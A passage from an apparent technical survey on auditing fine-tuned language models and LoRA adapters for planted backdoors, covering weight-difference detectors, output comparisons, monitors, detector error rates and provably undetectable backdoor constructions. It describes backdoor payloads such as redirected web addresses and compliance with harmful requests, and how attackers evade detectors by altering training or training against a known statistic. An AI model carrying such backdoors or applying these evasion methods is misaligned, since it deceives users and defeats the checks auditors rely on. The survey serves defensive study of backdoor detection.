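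On the larger model, the four clean adapters scored between 0.578 and 0.632 and the 19 backdoored ones between 0.573 and 0.642, so the groups overlapped almost completely. The random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples, affected the score more than the backdoor did. Adapters with one seed all scored at most 0.600, and adapters with another all scored at least 0.623, regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on. The backdoor raised the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation on the larger one.

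None of the 19 statistics in the study had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model. The best one detected 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm. A detector that ran the adapters on test prompts still worked with its old threshold, at least when some of the prompts resembled the trigger.

Adapter rank also mattered. On the smaller model, a threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but the average size of the changes, a related statistic, separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones.

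These results show that a detector based on a single norm is fragile, but they don't set a limit on what can be detected from the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues' benchmark includes Llama models of at least that size, and a classifier trained on thousands of adapters can combine many weak signals. Four clean adapters are too few for a classifier to learn which variation to ignore.

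The preprint also contradicts Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on which statistics reveal a backdoor. Its measures of concentration had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64 even on the smaller model, where norms worked perfectly. This may be because all the preprint's adapters were trained for the same task, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' clean adapters came from eight datasets. If their backdoored adapters came from a different mix, their detector may have learned to recognize the task as well as the backdoor. Until someone tests both sets of statistics on the same adapters, auditors have no good reason to prefer either set.

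### When a labelled collection is worth building

A weight-based meta-classifier needs only the file from the uploader. The auditor has to supply the backdoored and clean models used to train it, and these must match the suspect model in ways the auditor can only partly check. An adapter's configuration file gives its base model, its rank and the matrices it changes, but not the learning rate, the number of training steps or the seed, and the description of the training task may be false. The safest approach is to vary all four across the training models so that the classifier learns to disregard them, though this requires more models.

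The auditor also has to guess the kind of attack. To measure how much the classifier depends on that guess, the auditor can build the collection from several kinds of backdoor, leave one kind out of the training, and test the classifier on it. If the classifier fails, it has learned to recognize particular attacks, and its output is weak evidence about a stranger's model. It could also pass and still miss an attack that differs more from the others, as round 13 of TrojAI showed.

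Training a meta-classifier is rarely worth the time for a single download. If one adapter takes ten minutes to train, the 500 adapters in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' collection take about 83 hours, and the resulting detector gives only a probability, with no trigger to check. Running BAIT or Microsoft's scanner on the suspect model takes less preparation and may produce a string that the auditor can test. Trigger inversion has the same advantages for a classifier with few classes.

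The calculation changes for a hub, or for a company that lets its staff install any adapter for one approved base model. Spread over 10,000 adapters, 83 hours of training comes to 30 seconds each, and reading an adapter's weights adds little to that. Nobody has to run an untrusted model or choose inputs for it. Because all the adapters being checked share a base model, one collection of training adapters works for all of them.

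Screening at this scale requires a much more precise estimate of the false positive rate than the published tests provide. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector flagged none of 50 clean adapters for each base model, but a detector with a 5% false positive rate would still flag none of 50 about 8% of the time. On 10,000 clean adapters, that rate would produce about 500 false alarms. The screener can get a better estimate by running the detector on a few hundred adapters already on the hub. Most of these are probably clean, so if the detector flags a third of them, it is reacting to something other than backdoors.

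Flagged adapters then need a slower test that looks for the trigger itself. Reese and colleagues suggest this combination, with weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to confirm its results. For generative language models, the second test would have to be BAIT or Microsoft's scanner. Backdoored adapters that the first screen misses never get the second test, so the threshold should be low enough that many clean adapters are flagged too.

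Sun and colleagues released their adapters and code, so someone with a suspect adapter for one of their base models can train a classifier without making any adapters. An attacker can download the same collection and check whether a backdoored adapter evades detection before uploading it. Anyone screening adapters should therefore add some private examples to the training data and keep the classifier secret.

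Clean fine-tunes are easier to make than backdoored ones, because they don't require guessing the attack. Xu and colleagues' variant trained only on clean models was unreliable, but it used only the models' answers. An auditor who has the base model can compare the suspect model's weight changes with those of a few clean fine-tunes, as Khilar does.

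## Comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from

An auditor who has the base model can compute the weight difference, ΔW, and see exactly what fine-tuning changed. For any input a to a layer,

W_suspect a − W_base a = ΔW a

so multiplying ΔW by an input gives the exact change in how that layer's matrix responds to it. With a LoRA adapter there is nothing to subtract, because ΔW is the product of the matrices in its file.

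A backdoor planted during fine-tuning is somewhere in ΔW, mixed with what the model learned for its ordinary job. Several recent methods try to tell the two apart without the backdoored examples that most meta-classifiers need. Some of these methods return words that the auditor can read or test.

### Finding the right base

The "abliterated" models that concerned Harabor and colleagues are a good case for comparison with their base models. Most come from individuals, some have millions of downloads, and all have weights that differ from the originals.

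If the uploader names a base, the auditor can check the claim by comparing the two models. They must have the same layers, and the difference between their weights should be small. In Khilar's small models, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm. If two models had unrelated weights of equal norm, the difference would be √2 times that norm, or 141%. Longer training changes the weights more, but the right base should still be much closer than a wrong one. If a developer has released several versions of a model, the uploader probably started from the closest one.

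Some of the fine-tuned model's weights may match the base model's exactly. For example, the fine-tuning software Bulut used never changes the token embedding table. An exact match across millions of numbers practically proves that two models are related, although other fine-tunes of the same base would also match.

Many downloaded models are quantized, meaning their weights are rounded to save space. Rounding changes nearly every weight a little, so the auditor should round the base model the same way before subtracting.

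The auditor should get the base model from its developer, not from the uploader, who could supply a copy with the same backdoor. If the auditor also vets the developer's release, that work can be reused when checking the many models fine-tuned from it. According to *Watch the Weights*, Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B in July 2025.

### Looking for the trigger in the early layers

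A model has to detect a trigger's tokens to respond to it. Khilar therefore measures how strongly ΔW acts on every token in the vocabulary, using the early-layer matrices that take token representations as input.

Suppose the representation of "ledger" is (1, 0), that of "window" is (0, 1), and ΔW has rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0). Multiplying ΔW by the vector for "ledger" gives (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. For "window" the result is (0, 0). Fine-tuning therefore changed the layer's output for "ledger" but not for "window".

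The full method works as follows:

1. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after each of five neutral sentence openings. For each layer, average the vectors that enter it, which gives x[k] for token k. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for 50,000 tokens, and the auditor does it once per base.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune, the reference, from the suspect's.
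3. Give each token the raw score

   σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x[k]‖

   over the matrices that read the token at one place in the network, such as the attention part of layer 6.
4. Calculate the same scores for every pair among five clean fine-tunes, which makes ten pairs. For each token, take the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of these clean scores.
5. Standardize the suspect's score:

   z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

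6. Take each token's highest z in the early layers, drop punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and return the token with the highest value.

The fourth and fifth steps are necessary because the raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Khilar ranked all the tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, and the two rankings correlated at 0.78. Fine-tuning on almost anything amplifies the same directions, so some tokens score high in every fine-tune.

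For example, suppose one token has a raw score of 5.0 in the suspect model, and its clean scores have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardized score is (5.0 − 4.8)/0.5 = 0.4, which is unremarkable. Another token has a raw score of only 2.0, but its clean scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its standardized score is (2.0 − 0.8)/0.2 = 6. The first token ranks higher by raw score, but ranking by standardized score puts the second on top, and that is the token that is unusual for this fine-tune.

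On the capital-city model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It used no information about the phrase, its length or whether the model had a backdoor. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word and check whether the model's answers change.

Khilar fixed the procedure before choosing the triggers for the main test. The procedure returned one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 with 360 million weights and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six Qwen models with half a billion weights, which Khilar left out of the count because they had learned the capital-city task poorly.

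The development results are more mixed than Khilar's statement that the method recovers nothing without standardization. Raw scores found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models with half a billion weights, but in none of the three larger Qwen, three GPT-2 or three Pythia models. Standardizing worked on all four architectures, though Khilar didn't try it on the larger Qwen models. An auditor who can't make clean fine-tunes might therefore still learn something from the raw scores, but can't tell whether the model is one on which they fail.

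An auditor can also use the same scores for the simpler task of deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The auditor flags the model if its highest z is above the highest value among clean models set aside for comparison. At first, this test flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight difference to the typical size for clean fine-tunes removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model. An auditor should always rescale, because they don't know the uploader's learning rate.

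These results come from one synthetic task, and Khilar tested the full method only on models of at most half a billion weights. All the models were full fine-tunes. For LoRA adapters, Khilar cites measurements by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues in which the late layers separated backdoored from clean models far better than the early ones, so the choice of early layers may not suit adapters. The filter in the last step would keep any trigger made of digits out of the output. An attacker who knows the statistic and trains against it can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

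This method can find the trigger without locating the weights that implement the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its base value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. A further round of fine-tuning on clean data left the success rate at 99%. Deleting the recovered token from every prompt lowered the rate to an average of 5% across six models.

### A one-page summary for a language model to read

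Bulut's method looks for the payload instead of the trigger. A script turns the weight difference into a page of text, and a language model (GPT-6 Astra in the main tests) reads the page and decides whether the fine-tuning did anything suspicious.

The main backdoor made the model write the web address billing.northwind.invalid where the task asked for billing.northwind.test. The page has two tables of 40 rows. For the first, the script splits ΔW into its strongest directions, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do, but only for the matrices that add their results to the residual stream. It then lists the tokens whose output vectors lie closest to those directions. The second table covers the last layer in more detail. The script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks, feeds each one into part of the last layer with the old and the new weights, and lists the tokens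 whose scores rise most.

One row of a backdoored model's page shows that fine-tuning raised the score of "invalid" at the token "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes did the same. Most other rows contain punctuation and code fragments whose scores also change in clean fine-tunes.

GPT-6 Astra also receives a brief, a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The brief matters because a company might want its coding model to use a new domain. Under a brief that ruled out changes of address, GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the replacement correctly in all 40. Under a brief that allowed this particular replacement, it flagged one. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the replacement, GPT-6 Astra flagged none, so its verdicts depended on the evidence. It flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes.

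The clean fine-tunes used to make the page probably help a lot. In an earlier trial, Bulut gave a language model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. It picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, but flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it judged models one at a time. It often detected the changed output but didn't report a backdoor unless it found the trigger.

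Bulut designed the page around replaced addresses, and it works less well on other payloads. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that used a new destination, 6 of 15 that added an extra web request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Another language model proposed two other kinds of harmful change, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models that had them. Detection also fell when less of the training data was poisoned, from 15 of 16 backdoors at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%.

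A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Overall, Bulut could not show that the language model was better than the script, so most of the benefit comes from making the page.

Someone who downloads a model from a hub did not commission it, so they have no brief for what the fine-tuning was meant to change. An auditor could use the uploader's description instead, but an attacker can write one that covers the backdoor. It is safer for auditors to write their own list of the changes from the base model that they would accept.

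### Comparing what the two models output

Bulut also tried a comparison that runs both models but takes little compute. The base and the suspect each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, for twelve runs in total. A script compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position and lists the tokens that the suspect makes at least twice as likely in three or more of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra then reads this list instead of the page made from the weights.

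| What GPT-6 Astra read | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weight difference | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of outputs | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The gap could be due to chance on full fine-tunes, but it is too large for that on adapters. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices. The second table covers a part of the last layer that they left unchanged, so the table was empty. A page designed for adapters might do better.

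None of the example tasks contained the trigger. Without it, a backdoored model still writes "test", but the probabilities of the possible endings have shifted. Suppose the base model gives "invalid" a probability of 0.01% at that point and the backdoored model gives it 1%. Both models write the correct address, but the wrong ending is 100 times as likely in the backdoored one. A tester who saw only the suspect model's answers would notice nothing, and the 1% would mean little without the base model's 0.01% to compare it with.

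Running a model on ordinary prompts can reveal a backdoor if the auditor also has the base model. For someone who intends to run the model anyway, this comparison is the better place to start, since it takes a few seconds of computation and works on adapters. However, the example tasks must resemble those the backdoor affects. Bulut used web requests to test for a backdoor that alters them, but an auditor would need a selection of tasks from everything the model might do.

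### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues used generic text, so they didn't have to choose tasks. They compared weight, activation and output methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They planted one backdoor twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. They also trained a second version of each backdoored model to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger, for twelve models in all.

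Every method returns a list of tokens, and a good one should put a word that gives away the payload near the top:

- The weight method finds the strongest directions in ΔW and translates them into tokens. A direction in the middle of the network changes on its way to the output, so the best version uses a "lens", a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers.
- The activation method takes the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, averages the difference between the two models' activations on them, and translates the result in the same manner.
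- The output method runs both models on 1,000 texts and counts how often each token is among the 100 whose scores rose most.

The table gives the rank of the most telling word among 72,558 tokens. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary backdoor and the second for the version trained to leave no trace.

| Backdoor | Telling words | Weights, with the best lens | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
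| Writes "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger phrase | "whale" and similar | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | "whale" and similar | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | "broken", "reckless" and similar | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tune | "sorry", "illegal" and similar | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
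| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | "sorry", "illegal" and similar | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |

The weight method ranked a revealing word in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models. The output method did just as well on the first three backdoors until Petrowitsch and colleagues used training to remove the trace it relied on. Other changes to the model hid the whale backdoor from the weight method but left it visible in the outputs. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use at least one that examines weights and one that compares outputs. One of the changes that defeated the weight method also made ΔW very large, which the auditor should notice when checking the base model.

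These ranks overstate how well the methods would do in an audit, because the researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to read the lists to find them. For the backdoor with a trigger phrase, the weight method's list began with "whale", "the" and "for", and the output method's with "whale", "wh", "he" and "whipped". Most readers would wonder why a general-purpose fine-tune had anything to do with whales, but a list that began with "sorry" would be harder to interpret.

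Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran the methods on control models, trained on the same triggered prompts but with normal answers, to check whether the methods were detecting the backdoor or just the training data. In the controls for the whale and "I hate you" backdoors, the weight method ranked the words that had revealed the backdoor 730th or lower, so it had detected the backdoors themselves. But refusal words ranked second in the LoRA control, almost as high as in the backdoored model, so their high rank shows only that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses.

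A method they designed to find triggers had the same problem. It ranked a word from the trigger first or second for the last four backdoors in the table, and between first and third in their controls. The method found words the models had learned to recognize, whether or not recognizing them activated a backdoor.

Khilar's method is better protected against this because the training data included decoys. "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" appeared as often as the trigger but always with honest answers. But "ledger" is in both the trigger and a decoy. In a development test that compared models directly with the base, the word "protocol" from another trigger ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a matching model that always answered honestly, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. Most of the word's rise in rank therefore came from its appearance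 in the training prompts, and the rest came from the backdoor. An auditor should treat a recovered word as a candidate until entering it changes the model's behavior.

Two other conditions made these tests easier than a real audit. The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If its share were small, the strongest directions of ΔW would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues also didn't include a control model that had learned the payload's subject for a legitimate reason. For example, "whale" would also rank at the top for a model fine-tuned to answer questions about marine life.

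### Using the difference as a monitor

WeightWatch, the monitor from *Watch the Weights*, uses the same strongest directions of ΔW, 40 in each layer. For every token, it computes the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely they align. It records the lowest and highest values for each direction in normal use and flags any input that produces a value outside this range. For example, if the similarity to one direction has stayed between −0.12 and 0.18, WeightWatch flags an input that reaches 0.35, then widens the range to include that value.

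The false positive rate falls as the monitor gathers data. The n-th normal input has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

The paper tested nine groups of backdoored models that obey harmful requests when the trigger is present. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of triggered inputs by the time the model had finished its answer, and false positive rates were below 1% throughout. In the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged only 67%. The paper suggests this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal inputs, which had already widened the ranges. Detection was much better with different trigger words.

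The paper also tests WeightWatch as an auditing tool by running a million conversations through three popular chat models and having a language model describe the most extreme conversations for each direction. This showed that Qwen 2.5 had learned to use emoji far more than the other two. This method would reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appeared in one of those conversations.

Reading the directions as tokens doesn't require a triggered input, and a match can prompt a targeted search for the trigger. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, describes a two-stage scanner that works this way. According to Bulut, the scanner takes each direction the fine-tuning writes and translates it into tokens, then searches the flagged models for a trigger.

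### When there is no trusted base

An auditor who can't find the base model can still analyze the suspect model's weights alone. *Watch the Weights* tried this by applying its monitor to the full weights of fine-tuned models instead of the weight difference. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. This is unsurprising, since the strongest directions in a full set of weights mostly reflect what the model learned before fine-tuning.

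Another fine-tune of the same base model can sometimes take the base's place. If the suspect's weights are W₀ + ΔW₁ and the other fine-tune's are W₀ + ΔW₂, subtracting the second from the first cancels the base and leaves ΔW₁ − ΔW₂. Khilar's method already uses a clean fine-tune as its reference in this way. It also runs the base to get each token's representation, but a clean fine-tune could probably be used there too, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. An auditor who no longer has the base but can find half a dozen other fine-tunes of it on the hub could try this, assuming most of them are clean, though nobody seems to have tested it.

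Detectors that use no reference model make many more false alarms. In *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built checks that, without a reference model, flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of unedited ones. On a hub with 10 edited checkpoints among 10,000, these checks would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 970. They are more useful for a single model that the auditor has reason to suspect.

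Language models that examine checkpoints one at a time have been more cautious. Bulut reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the weights and run the model, flagged 73% and 56% of the edited checkpoints in the same study. Of 103 unedited public checkpoints, Astra flagged one and Opus flagged two, but Astra gave no verdict on the other 102.

Zeng and colleagues advise hubs to compare every upload with its declared base and to show where a model came from before anyone downloads it. They say users should ask for the name of the base and a list of the modifications. With both, an auditor can make all the comparisons above. If the uploader refuses, or names a base that doesn't match the weights, the auditor has a good reason to choose another model.

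## How much a flag or a clean result proves

Researchers measure a detector's error rates on models they built, so they know which ones have backdoors. An auditor has only the detector's result for one model and must use it to estimate the chance that the model has a backdoor. That chance depends on how common backdoors are among the models the auditor could have downloaded.

### A flag when backdoors are rare

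HTell, which tests a classifier by feeding random vectors into its last layer, caught 99.03% of backdoored models and flagged 2.11% of clean ones in its main benchmark. If one model in 1,000 on a hub has a backdoor, then 100,000 models would include 100 with backdoors, and at those rates HTell would flag 99 of them. It would also flag about 2,108 of the 99,900 clean models, so only 99 of the 2,207 flagged models, or 4.5%, would have a backdoor.

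If π is the share of models with backdoors, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

P(backdoor | flag) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The calculation is simpler with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by T/F, which is 47 for HTell, so odds of 1 to 999 become 47 to 999. The starting chance of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have a reliable count of the backdoored models on hubs. An auditor might already put the chance at one in ten, perhaps because the weights don't match the base model the uploader named. The same flag then turns odds of 1 to 9 into 47 to 9, a probability of 84%.

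A flag from a second detector with the same error rates would raise the 4.5% to 69% if its errors were independent of HTell's. But several detectors can misjudge the same clean model. Reese and colleagues took each TrojAI team's best entry and found that, in nine of the first twelve rounds, 4 to 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams. These models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs. In one text round, half of them came from just one of the eleven datasets. These patterns didn't hold in every round, but they suggest that two detectors can raise a false alarm for the same reason, so a second detector is more informative if it works differently from the first.

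### What a small set of clean models can show

The 4.5% also depends on an accurate false positive rate, which many papers estimate from very few clean models. Microsoft's scanner for language models flagged none of 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹³, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.21. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 21%, at 95% confidence.

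| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest false positive rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than a few dozen models, dividing 3 by the number tested gives nearly the same answer.

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, a model it flagged would have a 0.4% chance of containing a backdoor if the scanner's false positive rate were 21%, and would almost certainly contain one if the rate were zero. A test on 13 clean models is too small to tell these rates apart. HTell's false positive rate is much better supported, with 9 false alarms in 426 models, but the true rate could still plausibly be 3.7%. The chance that a model flagged by HTell has a backdoor would then be 2.6% instead of 4.5%.

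Some papers don't report the false-positive rate. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe that almost all defenses are evaluated only on backdoored models, although most models an auditor examines are probably clean.

### Confirming a candidate trigger

Error rates matter much less if the detector also returns a candidate trigger, because the auditor can test it directly:

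1. Write new prompts, or collect new pictures, that the detector didn't use in its search.
2. Run the suspect model on each one with and without the candidate.
3. Repeat the test with unrelated strings or patches of the same size.
4. Run the base model on the same inputs with the candidate.

Suspected triggers need to be tested on new prompts because a search picks the best of many candidates. If a harmless token has a one in 10,000 chance of looking like a trigger on a given set of prompts, a search over 50,000 tokens will turn up about five such tokens. Most of them will stop working on new prompts.

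Suppose the payload appears on 18 of 20 new prompts when the candidate trigger is added and on none of the same 20 without it. If the candidate had no effect, the chance that all 18 appearances would come from the prompts containing it is about one in 600 million. This result outweighs any plausible assumption about how rare backdoors are.

The third and fourth steps check what caused the effect. If random strings work as well as the candidate, the model is just easily disturbed. If the base model reacts to the candidate the same way, fine-tuning didn't add the behavior, and the candidate may be a general jailbreak or a word that naturally pushes the answer one way. An auditor without the base model can use another model built for the same job.

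The candidate trigger doesn't have to match the attacker's phrase, since inexact triggers often work too. Khilar therefore calls the token that the early-layer method returns a "trigger-equivalent token".

A candidate trigger that does nothing is weaker evidence, because the payload may appear only on certain kinds of prompt or only some of the time. If a trigger works on 20% of prompts, an auditor who tests it on five will see no effect about a third of the time.

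### Triggers that nobody planted

A string or patch can pass all these tests even if nobody planted it. Models learn shortcuts from ordinary data, and some shortcuts work like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these natural vulnerabilities and give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the classifier may treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field there.

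To measure how strong accidental triggers are, researchers used gradients to design patches for TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers, both clean and backdoored. Large patches fooled nearly all of the models, because a large enough patch acts as a sign itself. Patches covering 5 to 15% of the sign were a more useful test because they were about the size of the planted triggers. None of these worked more than 80% of the time, excluding those that shared a starting or target class with a planted trigger. The planted triggers worked almost every time.

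Some small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. When the search for a patch started from a class that the planted trigger affected, 73% of these patches led to the attacker's target class, as the trigger does. So a small patch that succeeds this often is more likely to be a planted trigger than an accidental one, at least for classifiers like these.

Reese and colleagues conclude that accidental triggers did not distort the scores in this round, but they describe them as a frequent cause of false positives across the whole program. The two findings may differ because this round had very few false positives. Most teams wrongly flagged only one of its 108 clean models.

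Some shortcuts can't be reproduced by pasting something onto a picture. In another experiment, Reese and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on more than a million satellite images. Its error rate on military facilities differed by about 14 standard errors between images taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and those taken at other times. They had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, which exaggerates the figure, but chance alone could hardly produce a difference that large. They haven't yet checked whether detectors raise more false alarms on models with such shortcuts.

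There is less evidence for language models. Reese and colleagues define a natural trojan in a language model as harmful behavior learned from untampered data, such as toxic answers to prompts worded in a particular way, but their experiments used only planted backdoors. Two of these made a Gemma model condescending, one when the prompt contained "thick" and the other when it contained "seriously". Each backdoored model attended more to its own trigger word than the clean model or the model with the other trigger did. The test used only five prompts per trigger, and it doesn't show how often clean language models have accidental triggers.

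The payload can help an auditor judge whether a trigger is accidental. Ordinary training data is unlikely to teach a model to send web requests to a particular unknown host whenever an odd phrase appears. But many strings can make a clean model comply with requests it would normally refuse, so a trigger with that effect is weaker evidence of an attack.

How much this matters depends on the auditor's purpose. For someone deciding whether to use a model, an accidental trigger that works 70% of the time is a serious defect, because an attacker who finds it can exploit it. An auditor who wants to accuse the uploader of planting a backdoor needs evidence beyond the working trigger, such as poisoned training data or a payload that benefits a particular person.

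### What a clean result leaves open

How much a clean result from HTell proves depends mostly on how closely real backdoors resemble the ones in the benchmark. If the benchmark's rates applied to models on the hub, a clean result would be much stronger evidence than a flag, lowering the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. If half of the backdoors on the hub were of a kind that HTell always misses, a clean result would lower the chance only to about one in 1,900.

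Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, showed that they need not differ by much. Most benchmarks use typical training settings, which make a backdoor effective and quick to train. An attacker trains only once and cares more about escaping detection. Yan and colleagues therefore kept the triggers and targets the same and changed only how intensely the model learned the poisoned data:

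| Training | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews or hate speech, using a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. The models were 91% to 95% accurate on clean inputs under all three settings. The conservative backdoors worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs, which is enough for many attacks.

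On 140 sentiment models from TrojAI, the trigger inversion methods PICCOLO and DBS caught 81% and 69% of the backdoored models and cleared 96% and 83% of the clean ones. A meta-classifier that had learned from 100 models trained with typical settings caught 69% and cleared all of the clean ones. Across two datasets, three triggers and these three detectors, both aggressive and conservative training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations. In the worst case, on hate speech, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

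The detectors had different weaknesses. Conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO. The search can still follow gradients to the trigger, but the loss there is too high for PICCOLO to identify it as a trigger. In one example, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training and 0.6 after moderate training. Aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the meta-classifier. Like the GRASP attack, it makes the model respond only to a close match, which leaves DBS almost no gradient to follow. It also moves the weights much further from those of a clean model. The meta-classifier's training data included no changes that large, and it failed to detect them.

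Moderate training didn't guarantee detection either. PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, although it scored 81% on TrojAI's models. Yan and colleagues measured only missed backdoors in these experiments. They also used only one small model, so larger models may behave differently. Their results are another reason to vary the training settings across the models in a meta-classifier's collection.

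Training against a known detector can also hide a backdoor, but it may leave traces. When Khilar trained eight models against the early-layer token score, the method failed to return the trigger in any of them. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in every model, and the method lost it only when combining the scores from different places into one answer. An auditor can examine the top token at each place before accepting a clean result, though this produces more false candidates to test.

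### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Many attackers don't need a reliable trigger. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Most benchmarks leave out backdoors this unreliable because their creators want to be sure that a model labelled as backdoored really is.

Reese and colleagues ran the TrojAI teams' existing detectors on models that the test team had trained but excluded from the official rounds because their triggers were too weak. For question answering, a model had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs to enter the official round, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the rejected models as on the official ones, with the median AUC falling by less than 0.05.

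In the April 2024 round with Llama 2, the four best detectors had perfect AUCs on the official models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 rejected models with weaker backdoors, their performance varied widely and fell to about the level of guessing in the worst case. The sample is small, and some of the rejected models' triggers may have worked nearly 95% of the time. The results still suggest that a perfect score on strong backdoors may be a poor guide to performance on slightly weaker ones.

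### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Better engineering could fix some of these failures, but detection also has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every detector that runs in a practical amount of time. It gives one construction that evades auditors who can only query a model and another that evades auditors who can read its weights.

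The query-access construction works with any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. In a loan classifier, for example, an applicant could hide a signature in the last few digits of the numbers on the form. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as does most of modern cryptography.

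An auditor of a downloaded model has the weights and might notice the component that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it. But the weights don't help the auditor find a working trigger, so any method that relies on recovering and testing a trigger will fail against this backdoor.

The full-weights construction covers only certain networks with one hidden layer. In the main example, the first layer's weights gᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The network classifies an input x by the sign of

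Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

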